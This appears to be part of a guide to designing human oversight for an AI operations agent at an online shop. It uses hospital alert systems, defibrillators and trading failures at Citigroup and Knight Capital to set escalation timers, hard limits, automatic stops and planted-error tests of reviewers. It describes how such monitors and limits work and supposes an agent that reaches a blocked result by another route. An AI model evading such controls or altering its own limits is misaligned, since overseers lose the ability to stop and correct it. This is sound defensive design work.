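Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, the electronic health records company Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means it perfectly separates patients with sepsis from those without.

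*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. The model's reported success rate also fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting their suspicions, and an alert saves no time if the doctor is already treating the problem.

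The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and it scored between 0.82 and 0.92. When it was right, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the health system.

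But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. If each check takes a nurse three minutes, that is one to two hours per patient found. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether patients did better.

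### Who receives the alert

TREWS, a sepsis detection system developed at Johns Hopkins, shows its alert in the patient's record and prompts a clinician to enter an evaluation. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. These response rates are good for a hospital, but an hour is far too long to wait when a database is failing.

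Other hospitals alert someone else as well as the doctor. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies of AI systems in live use. In one, a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients, the software flagged possible sepsis to the doctor and automatically messaged a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Part of the reduction may be because a pharmacist can prepare the drug while the doctor is with another patient, but the trial didn't test the two alerts separately.

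COMPOSER, another sepsis system in the review, alerts emergency nurses. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and about one alert in five was correct. Patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse acknowledged the alert and intended to notify a doctor immediately. Acknowledging an alert is therefore different from taking charge of the case, and the shop's call system needs to record which one happened.

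The most elaborate route is at Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar 2020) describes a program that calculates every hour how likely a ward patient is to die or need intensive care unexpectedly. It raises an alert when the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients.

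This alert goes to a specially trained nurse working remotely, and ward staff never see it. The remote nurse reads the patient's record and, if necessary, calls a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse examines the patient and contacts the doctor, who can start emergency treatment or move the patient to intensive care. Rapid-response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients to leave when they are called.

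This route has three handovers, so it would be too slow for a decision needed within five minutes. It works here because the warning comes hours ahead. The program detects only about half of the patients who deteriorate, so ward staff still have to watch for the others.

### Do quick answers help, or do easier cases get them?

Among patients with a TREWS alert, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when none did, after adjustment for measured differences. Taj and colleagues rate this comparison at serious risk of bias, because a clinician's speed may depend on the patient's condition, how clear the diagnosis is and how many staff are on duty.

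An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 60% of patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% chance of dying, while 40% have a confusing illness and a 20% chance. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Even if prompt confirmation has no effect on survival, 12.5% of the promptly confirmed patients will die, compared with 16.7% of the rest. If the sickest patients get the fastest response, the bias can instead make prompt confirmation look less effective than it is.

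Escobar avoided this problem by comparing hospitals that had switched on the program with hospitals that hadn't yet. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the adjusted risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower where the program was running (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). But the hospitals mostly didn't adopt the program in random order. The researchers found no clear change in treatment that could explain the lower death rate, and they couldn't rule out a broader change in hospital culture as the cause.

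The largest recent randomised trial, SCREEN, covered 60,055 patients on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. The software sent an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to both the patient's nurse and doctor, who were expected to acknowledge it. Critical Care Reviews reports that nurses acknowledged 73% of alerts and doctors 72%.

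About the same share of patients died in hospital with the alerts (3.2%) as without them (3.1%). Adjusted for changes over time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts. The adjustment makes sense because wards switched to the alerts one after another during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the finding of lower risk depends heavily on it. Patients on wards with alerts were more likely to start dialysis and to catch a gut infection linked to antibiotics.

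| System | Who received the alert first | How they responded | Result for patients | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Clinicians using the record | 53% evaluated within an hour | 3.3 points fewer deaths when confirmed within three hours | Observational, serious risk of bias |
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurses | Faster antibiotics only if the nurse meant to notify a doctor at once | 1.9 points fewer deaths | Before and after |
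| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses | Called a rapid-response nurse after reading the record | 16% lower risk of death | Hospitals with and without the program, mostly not randomised |
| Alert with pharmacist message | Doctor and pharmacist | Antibiotics 0.7 hours sooner | 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 | Randomised |
| SCREEN | Nurse and doctor together | Nurses acknowledged 73% | 15% lower risk of death, but only after adjustment | Randomised by ward |

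Taj and colleagues conclude that such systems reliably speed up care, but that the evidence that they save lives is weaker. Four of the nine studies they reviewed reported fewer deaths, and only one of those four was randomised. In that trial, software read heart tracings and warned the responsible doctor about high-risk patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died, compared with 4.3% without the warnings. The review does not include SCREEN, whose alert follows a fixed rule.

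*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, another 2026 review, also found mixed results, including a trial with no material effect on sepsis outcomes. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is the plan for a randomised trial at several hospitals that will add evidence on deterioration alerts.

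None of these studies varied only who received the alert, so they can't show that a remote nurse is better than a ward nurse. The evidence that the route matters is moderately good, since an alert helps only if someone changes what they do, but the evidence for any particular route is weak.

### Stroke software tells the specialist early

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, a specialist may be able to remove it, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Traditionally, a radiologist reads the scan and then calls the specialist. Newer software looks for signs of a blockage as soon as the scan is ready and, if it finds any, sends an alert to the specialist's phone. Meanwhile, the radiologist reads the scan as usual.

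If the software is right, the specialist can start preparing earlier. If it raises a false alarm, the specialist loses a few minutes. If it misses the clot, the radiologist can still find it and call as before. That depends on radiologists reading scans just as quickly and carefully when the software flags nothing. Otherwise they may make the same omission errors as Skitka's students.

Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of software in a randomised trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area. With the software, clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner after patients arrived. The main outcome was how soon treatment began, so the trial is better evidence for faster treatment than for better recovery.

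The shop can copy this arrangement when a database fails. The agent can alert the database specialist and the engineer on duty at the same time. The engineer still runs the normal checks, but the specialist can start reading before the engineer decides whether to ask for help.

### Why a defibrillator doesn't ask anyone

Sometimes even a direct call to a specialist takes too long. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient needs an electric shock within minutes. The American Heart Association has long estimated that the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for each minute without a shock or chest compressions. At that rate, a three-minute call to a heart specialist would reduce the patient's chance of survival by at least a fifth.

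An automated external defibrillator, the kind found in railway stations and offices, itself determines whether to give a shock. A bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device measures the heart's rhythm. It delivers a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. On many models the bystander has to press a button first, so that they can make sure nobody is touching the patient. The button isn't an approval gate, because an untrained bystander can't judge the rhythm.

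This is acceptable partly because the device answers one narrow question from a direct measurement, and its makers can test it on recorded rhythms whose classification experts have agreed on. The American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals call for it to withhold a shock from more than 99% of normal rhythms and to recognise more than 90% of clear cases of ventricular fibrillation. The bystander also provides a check by using the device only on someone who is unconscious and not breathing normally. Such a person will probably die without help, so a wrong decision to shock does far less harm than it would to a healthy person.

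The shop's closest equivalent is switching to a standby copy that is less than two minutes behind. The agent can read the copy's delay directly, and the engineers can test the agent's decisions on old failures. Blocking traffic is less similar because the agent can't tell an attack from a popular sale by counting requests.

### Work out the timers backwards from the deadline

For the shop, escalation starts with a call list and a timer for each person on it. Someone who is asleep or away from a desk has to accept the call, reach a screen and judge the case, and the action has to take effect before time runs out.

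Suppose the shop allows one minute to accept a call. An engineer then needs three minutes to reach a screen, plus half a minute to judge a traffic block or two minutes to judge a database switch. Lifting a block takes a few seconds, and the switch takes up to a minute.

| At night | Traffic block | Database switch, copy 20 minutes behind |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision window | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
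| Time for one person to accept, reach a screen and decide | 4.5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Does one call fit? | No | No |
| What the agent does meanwhile | Blocks the addresses for 10 minutes | Stores new orders in a queue |
| Time available after that step | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| People who can each have a full turn | 2, finishing after 9 minutes | 3, finishing after 18 minutes |
| Latest useful time to accept a call | About 6 minutes | 14 minutes |

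Both original windows are too short for even one call at night, however good the call list is. Both cases depend on a holding action, which the agent has to start before it calls anyone.

During the day, when engineers are at their screens, the shop can allow half a minute to accept a case. One person could then decide on a database switch in two and a half minutes. Two people in turn would use the whole five-minute window, leaving no time for the switch itself, so storing orders is still sensible.

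The agent should block traffic before getting permission, even during the day, because waiting a minute for an answer during a real attack would use up half the time before the servers fail.

### Whom to call, and when to call the next person

The first call should go to someone who can both judge the case and act on it. Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses filter alerts before they reach ward staff, and the shop can use an automated checker to do the same. Using a junior employee just to decide whether to wake an engineer would add another six minutes.

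The alert should go to a phone that the person carries. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis*, a before-and-after study, found that patients were diagnosed sooner once alerts went to the hospital's telephone service, and sooner still once they went to nurses' mobile phones. An alert sent to a shared mailbox may not reach anyone responsible for acting on it, as happened with automatic warnings at a trading firm.

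The second call must not depend on the first person. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* traces many failures to rescue ward patients to reliance on an individual at the bedside to raise the alarm. It points to automatic notices to remote and senior staff as a way to add redundancy. The shop should run its timers in software separate from the agent, so that the calls continue even if the agent crashes or wrongly concludes that the problem is over.

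Each call needs two timers, one for accepting the call and one for making the decision. If the engineer doesn't accept within a minute, the software calls the next person. It does the same if the engineer accepts but hasn't decided when their turn ends, after 4.5 minutes for the block or six minutes for the switch. An engineer who can't help should be able to refuse the call, so that the software calls the next person immediately.

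For a database that fails at 02:20, the calls could go like this:

| Time | If nobody accepts | If each person accepts but doesn't decide |
|---|---|---|
| 02:20 | Call the first engineer | Call the first engineer |
| 02:21 | Call the second engineer | – |
| 02:22 | Call the operations manager | – |
| 02:23 | Start again from the top of the list | – |
| 02:26 | Keep calling | Call the second engineer |
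| 02:32 | Keep calling | Call the operations manager |
| 02:38 | Too late for a full review before the queue fills | Last decision due |
| 02:40 | The queue is full | The queue is full |

Calling everyone at once would be faster. If each of the three people independently has a 70% chance of accepting within a minute, someone accepts within a minute 97% of the time. Calling them one after another gives the same 97% within three minutes, and usually wakes only one or two people. The shop can wait the extra two minutes while it stores orders. When it has no holding action, it should call everyone at once and stop the other calls as soon as one person accepts, so that two engineers don't issue conflicting commands.

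The real figure will probably be below 97%, because the same network fault can cut off several phones and people who work the same hours tend to sleep at the same time. It would help if one person on the list used a different phone network or lived in another time zone.

### What the call contains

The first message doesn't have to contain the whole approval request, because nobody can judge a database switch from a lock screen. It has to get the right person to a screen:

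> **The customer database failed at 02:20. New orders are going into a queue.**
>
> Decide by 02:38 whether to switch to a standby copy that is 20 minutes behind.
>
> If you don't accept by 02:21, the second engineer gets this call.
>
> [I'm taking this] [I can't]

Pressing the button means that an engineer has taken the case, not just seen the message, because someone can acknowledge a message and go back to sleep. The others on the list should then see who has taken it. If the case passes to a second engineer, the message should include what the first has checked, so that the second doesn't spend two minutes repeating it.

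The full request should be open when the engineer reaches the screen. Providers in the trauma experiment rarely changed an answer they had already given, so evidence that arrives after the engineer has answered may have little effect. The agent can spend the three minutes collecting the standby copy's delay, the database's error messages and the number of orders in the queue. It shouldn't restart or reorganise anything in that time unless the shop has approved the step as a holding action, because the engineer needs to find the system in the state the message describes.

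### When nobody answers, and who decides at night

If nobody has reviewed the traffic block after ten minutes, the agent can renew it once, provided separate monitoring still shows the flood. A mistaken block would then lose the shop at most 100 orders in 20 minutes. After that, the agent should let the block expire and keep calling. If the attack is real, the servers may fail, but the shop can bring them back later.

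For the database, the agent should stop accepting orders when the queue is full and tell customers that the shop is temporarily closed. This raises the cost from $500 to $2,000 a minute, but it is still better than automatically switching to a copy that is 20 minutes behind. Given how much weight the shop gives to lost paid orders, switching makes sense only if the outage would otherwise last more than 100 minutes, so there is still time to keep calling after the queue fills.

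The shop has to decide in advance what the on-call engineer may approve alone. If the engineer has to find a manager before switching the database, the manager needs at least another minute to accept the call and two to judge the case. A written limit avoids most of these delays. For example, the engineer could approve any switch that loses up to 600 orders. If the loss would be larger, the software would call the engineer and the operations manager at the same time.

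Whoever accepts the call needs the same authority to act. If only the first engineer has permission to switch the database, the second can only read the request. Kaiser Permanente's rapid-response nurse can examine a patient at any hour, but the program still needs a doctor to order the treatment. The shop's night list has to include enough people with the password, permission and training to carry out the decision.

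## Set limits and automatic stops for decisions too fast to review

Some systems act so fast that no call list can help. In May 2021, a fault at Citigroup's London brokerage made its software send an exchange about 600 orders a second, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators. The software had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time staff stopped it. A person reading one order a second would have needed more than 12 days to read them all.

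Trading firms therefore set limits before trading starts. People choose the limits, watch the totals and deal with whatever the limits stop, but they don't read each order.

### The controls on an order

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm. Three of its articles cover an order from just before it leaves the firm until someone cancels it.

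| When | What the firm must have | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order leaves | Automatic limits on its price, value and volume, and on the number of messages the firm sends | 15 |
| When a strategy repeats | A counter that switches the system off after a set number of executions, until a designated employee switches it on again | 15 |
| While the firm is trading | Live monitoring by the trader and by independent risk staff, with alerts within five seconds of an event | 16 |
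| In an emergency | A way to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange | 12 |

Article 15 also makes firms count an order against their limits as soon as they send it, whether or not the exchange has executed it. A firm may let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances and for that trade alone, after risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

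The five-second limit in Article 16 applies only to the alert. The regulation requires people to act "as soon as possible" but sets no specific time limit for them. It also requires firms to test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours.

The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU, and its legislation website still carried the text in July 2026.

### How a $58 million order became $444 billion

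On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The following timeline comes from the PRA's notice and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main regulator.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The trader starts preparing the sale. The tool that could have calculated it is unavailable. |
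| 08:48 | The team that monitors such orders is on leave and hands over to another desk. |
| 08:54 | The trader types 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit is worth more than $7,600, so the order comes to $444 billion. |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrides every warning that the system allows a trader to override. |
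| 08:56 | A last box shows the remaining total, about $196 billion. The trader clicks OK. |
| 08:56:40 | Selling begins. Within six seconds, the covering desk receives 284 alerts about large orders, and it escalates none of them. |
| By about 09:01 | An index of European shares has fallen by just over 4%. |
| 09:07 | The trader opens a separate risk screen and sees a large, growing position that shouldn't exist. |
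| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order. |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team sends its first email about the incident to the covering desk. It gets no reply and follows up four hours later. |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes and lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it almost £62 million.

The trader checked the order's size before sending it. But a price feed was missing, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

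### What stopped most of the sale

A hard block is a limit that the person at the screen can't override, while a soft warning is one they can click past. Citigroup's hard blocks cancelled every order for more than $2 billion of one share or more than 200 million shares. They stopped $248 billion of the sale because they didn't depend on anyone reading or judging anything.

The hard blocks applied to each share separately, however, and the basket contained 349 shares. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million each, far below the limit. The London desk had no hard block on the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident by cancelling the whole basket.

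That limit wouldn't have needed careful tuning, because it was about 70 times the sale the trader intended and less than 1% of the one they entered.

The missing price feed also affected the soft warning for the basket's total, which showed only that the system couldn't find the value and was at the bottom of the list of 711. A limit that can't get its data should block the action.

The trading software rejected another $7 billion of the order because of missing data and closed markets. It then suspended orders worth $163 billion after they had begun to trade, many because messages were going out too quickly. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed it, so the control stopped only eight orders.

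The trading software was also designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day to get a good price, which had the effect of a rate limit. Citigroup sold about $100 million a minute, which left time for a person to intervene. If the covering desk had cancelled the remaining sales after two minutes, the total would have been closer to $200 million than $1.4 billion.

Monitoring failed for several reasons. The covering desk normally watched clients' orders, and while the market fell, it was busy answering clients' questions and calling other desks to find the cause. The second team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The trader found the mistake by looking at a different system, which measured the firm's total position.

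In the May 2021 fault, staff had asked to have one duplicate check switched off, and a software bug switched off several others too. The monitoring staff relied on alerts from those checks, so they received no warning, and the exchange noticed the problem first. The shop's monitoring should therefore count the agent's actions itself, for example from the server logs, instead of relying on the limit to trigger an alert.

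### A $2 million limit with no stop attached

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more money in 2012, although no one had typed a wrong number. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings.

Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. On 1 August, customers' orders activated old code on that server. The old code no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after filling the customers' requests. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

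The positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, which didn't show the limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Staff could have caught the fault before trading began. From about 08:01, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that named the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and recipients generally didn't read them.

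Knight had no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect the system once trading started. They searched for the cause while the system was still sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too and made the losses grow faster.

Five-second alerts alone would have helped only a little. At Knight's average pace, its software made about 7,400 trades in five seconds, and staff would still have needed to find out what was wrong. An automatic stop at $2 million would have ended the incident before anyone understood it. Knight had the technology to do this, since one of its trading groups already shut down some of its strategies automatically when they reached their loss limits.

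### What EU supervisors now expect

The 2022 crash led EU supervisors to examine how firms check orders before sending them. They found that most firms had controls, but practices differed and weren't always robust. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, responded on 26 February 2026 with its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a non-binding document that sets out its expectations.

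ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. A block isn't hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, or if a trader can avoid it by splitting a large order into pieces. Firms should apply their size limits to the original order, to each piece and to the running total of the pieces. The running total is meant to catch software stuck in a loop, as Knight's was.

ESMA also wants soft warnings to require active input, such as retyping the order's details. Having to re-enter the amount might have helped the Citigroup trader notice that it was in the wrong field, though no experiment has tested this.

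The existing trading rules don't mention AI specifically, and the EU's AI Act doesn't currently list AI-based trading as high-risk. ESMA still expects firms to apply the existing controls to it. When a firm sets limits for an ordinary trading program that acts on signals from generative AI or another advanced method, it should consider the full range of signals that method might produce. Firms should also watch for small adjustments to a model that add up to a large, untested change in its behaviour.

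If software chooses an order's price, timing or size, ESMA (2026) considers the trading algorithmic and these rules apply, even if a trader authorises each order. ESMA may update the briefing as markets and technology develop.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

Exchanges have their own automatic stops, which pause trading for everyone. The best-known example is from 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

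A joint report by two American regulators traced the crash to a large sale of futures contracts that track a share index. The seller's algorithm was set to sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, points out that this limit was flawed because the first sales increased the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

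An agent's limit can fail in the same way if the agent's own actions raise it. Suppose the shop allows one restart for every ten error messages, and each restart produces 20. Every restart would then permit two more. The shop could avoid this by allowing a fixed number of restarts.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the price of the futures fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange didn't complete any trades. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told Congress that the price then rose more than 40 points.

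CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to place orders. The pause did come at the day's low, which fits that account, but the exchange was judging its own safeguard, and one case can't show what would have happened without it. The pause gave the market a chance to recover but didn't fix the seller's algorithm, which kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

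The five-second pause was long enough for trading firms' software to send new orders, but hardly long enough for a person to find out what was happening. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. The shop could use a pause that short to let an automated checker finish, but not to consult an engineer.

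### Can a pause cause a rush?

A pause that people can see coming may change what they do beforehand. If prices are falling and trading will soon halt, someone who might need to sell later has a reason to sell now. Those sales push prices closer to the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with such a halt, known as a circuit breaker. As prices in the model approached the threshold, they swung more sharply and trading surged, which made a halt more likely. Market data supported these predictions. In the model, a circuit breaker can leave investors as a whole better or worse off.

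In January 2016, China introduced a trading halt that began when the market fell by 5%. It triggered on two of the first four days, and China quickly abolished it, according to MIT Sloan. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior* found no magnet effect between China's first threshold and its second.

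These studies all face the difficulty that halts happen on days when many people already want to sell. There is reasonable evidence that trading can speed up as a halt approaches, but much less agreement on whether halts do more harm than good.

None of this research covers AI agents, and a limit inside one shop differs from a halt for a whole market. Still, the shop's staff may rush in a similar way. If they see that the agent has two restarts left today, they may ask for both immediately in case they need them later. The shop can reduce that incentive by letting an engineer restart servers after the agent reaches its limit.

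### Work out the limits for an agent

The shop can calculate an agent's limits from the damage it could do before someone stops it:

damage = loss per minute × minutes to stop.

Suppose a fault makes the agent restart servers over and over. Each restart takes the shop offline for about a minute and costs 20 orders, or $2,000. At night, stopping the agent could take ten minutes:

| Step | Minutes |
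|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert | 0.5 |
| The third person on the call list accepts | 3 |
| That person reaches a screen | 3 |
| They work out what the agent is doing | 3 |
| The stop takes effect | 0.5 |

By then the shop has lost $20,000. If it will accept losing at most $10,000 to one such fault, it can't rely on people alone. It could slow the agent to one restart every two minutes, which halves the loss per minute, but that works only if someone answers within the ten minutes. An automatic stop after five restarts keeps the loss to $10,000 even if nobody answers.

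The stop should last until an engineer lifts it, as Article 15 requires for repeated trades. If the allowance of five reset every ten minutes, a faulty agent could make 30 restarts an hour and cost the shop $60,000.

A slower fault needs a separate limit. An agent that restarts a server every 15 minutes never makes five restarts in ten minutes, but it makes 96 in a day, which costs $192,000. If the shop can tolerate losing $20,000 a day, it should also stop the agent after ten restarts in any 24 hours.

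Several agents can share a fault, especially if they run on the same model. Ten agents allowed five restarts each could make 50 in total. The shop should keep one count of restarts for all of them. Each agent has to reserve a restart from the shared allowance before it acts, because otherwise two agents could both see that one restart is left and both use it. If an agent can't access the shared count, it shouldn't restart anything.

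The loss from a traffic block depends on how many real customers it shuts out. The shop allows one renewal, so a mistaken block can last 20 minutes. To keep the loss within $10,000, the shop can let a block turn away at most $500 in orders a minute, or a quarter of its total. If someone always reviewed the block within ten minutes, it could turn away half the orders for the same loss. The shop should measure this limit in recent customers instead of addresses, since many customers can share one address.

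| Limit | Restarts | Traffic blocks | Fault it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | One server | Ten minutes | A single command that is too large |
| Over a short time | Five in ten minutes | One renewal | A fast loop |
| Cumulative | Ten in 24 hours | A quarter of recent customers shut out at once | A slow loop, or many small blocks |
| Across agents | The same totals, shared | The same total, shared | The same fault in several agents |

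Some stops respond to measured harm instead of counting actions. These need a lower threshold, because the harm continues while the stop takes effect:

threshold = largest tolerable loss − loss per minute × minutes the stop takes.

If the shop wants to lose no more than $10,000 in orders and the agent takes half a minute to stop, the stop should trigger when lost orders reach $9,000, leaving $1,000 for losses during that half minute.

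The limits also have to leave room for real emergencies. Regulators investigate the trading limits that failed, so their reports contain little about how often a limit blocks a sensible order. The shop can check its own limits against past incidents. If one incident took eight restarts in ten minutes to fix, a stop after five would have left customers waiting for an engineer. Making each restart cheaper would help more than raising the tolerable loss. If a spare server takes over during each restart and cuts the cost to $200, the same $10,000 tolerable loss allows 50 restarts.

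Nobody should be able to loosen a limit just because it gets in the way. In another of Citigroup's systems, traders changed a limit on quote size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, according to the PRA. They didn't know they needed it. The shop's agent should have no permission to change its own limits, and an engineer who wants to raise one during an outage should need a second person's agreement.

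### Where an agent can safely stop

Cancelling open orders doesn't reverse completed trades. Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares when its trader cancelled, and Knight still had to get rid of its unwanted positions. The European Commission requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market.

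Stopping between two linked actions can create a new risk. If a firm has bought futures for a client and stops halfway through selling shares to balance them, it is exposed to price changes. The shop's database switch also has a point after which it may be safest to finish.

The shop should decide on a safe state for each action, which is the condition in which the agent can leave things without causing further harm:

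- **Deleting backups:** Stop before the next file. The remaining backups are unaffected.
- **Restarting a server:** Finish the restart, since a server that is halfway through serves nobody. Don't start another.
- **Blocking traffic:** Make no new blocks, and let existing ones expire on time.
- **Storing orders during a database failure:** Keep storing them until the queue is full.

The last two depend on software outside the agent. If only the agent can lift blocks, stopping it would leave real customers shut out indefinitely. Stopping it would also halt all orders if nothing else can move them into the queue.

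An automatic stop should also restrict no more than the fault seems to require. ESMA describes responses that range from suspending one algorithm in one market to cancelling orders and withdrawing from trading altogether. After five restarts in ten minutes, the shop can first remove only the agent's permission to restart servers. If the agent then tries to get the same result another way, such as shutting servers down, the monitoring software should stop every action except the holding actions.

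Knight's failed repair is a reason to separate stopping an agent from repairing it. The engineer should first cut the agent's access to the affected servers, confirm in the servers' logs that the agent's commands have stopped, and only then look for the cause. The shop should reinstall an earlier version of the agent automatically only if it has tested that step on copies of its servers, even though the step may seem safe.

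Commands build up while the agent is stopped. If it runs them all immediately after restarting, it may hit the limit again or carry out commands that no longer make sense. The engineer should discard requests whose decision windows have closed, have the agent check the current state of the servers, and give it a smaller allowance for the first hour.

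## Test the oversight and adjust it as conditions change

The shop set its limits, call list and approval gates using estimates of how quickly its engineers answer and how many mistakes they catch. Some of those estimates came from tests the engineers knew about, and all of them will go out of date. To find out whether the arrangement works, the shop has to measure it during ordinary days and nights.

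### Six measures and their bad values

To measure the catch rate, the shop needs planted errors, which are wrong requests it deliberately puts in a reviewer's queue. It needs drills to measure the stopping time. It can calculate the other measures from its request log.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A bad value for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest waiting request | Time now minus time of arrival | More than 3 minutes for a database switch with a 5-minute window, because judging it takes 2 |
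| Time spent on each request | From opening the request to deciding | Engineers decide most switches in under a minute, too fast to catch much more than half of the wrong ones |
| Share answered within the decision window | Answers in time ÷ all requests | Below 90% |
| Refusal rate | Refusals ÷ answered requests | A sudden change, or almost no refusals while planted errors get through |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Planted errors refused ÷ planted errors shown | Below 60%, the rate the shop assumed when it chose the approval gate |
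| Time from alert to actual stop | From the alert to the agent's last command in the server logs | More than 10 minutes at night |

The shop has to count unanswered requests as late. If it leaves them out, its figures will look best when its reviewers are most overloaded.

Overall figures can also hide poor performance on one shift. If engineers answer 98% of 900 daytime requests in time but only 58% of 100 night requests, the overall rate is 94%, which looks acceptable even though 42% of night requests miss their window. The shop should calculate each measure separately for nights, weekends and each kind of action.

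### Why a high approval rate proves nothing on its own

If *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the catch rate and *r* the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses, then

approval rate = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) + *p* × (1 − *d*).

Very different values can give the same result. In this invented example, each reviewer sees 1,000 proposals.

| | Careful agent, attentive reviewer | Careless agent, inattentive reviewer |
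|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 15% |
| Good proposals refused | 2% | 1.5% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong actions that go ahead | 1 | 85 |

An approval can also hide a correction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time range or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would keep making those mistakes if it worked alone. The shop should count requests that engineers changed separately from those they approved as written. It should also link each approval to what happened afterwards. If approvals and reversals are both rising, the reviewers are probably getting less careful.

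### Plant errors at realistic hours and load

A planted error should look like an ordinary request and arrive when ordinary requests do, including at three in the morning and during a burst. The engineers should know that the shop plants errors, but not when. The software must recognise each planted request and refuse to run it even if an engineer approves it. It should also withdraw planted requests as soon as a real emergency begins.

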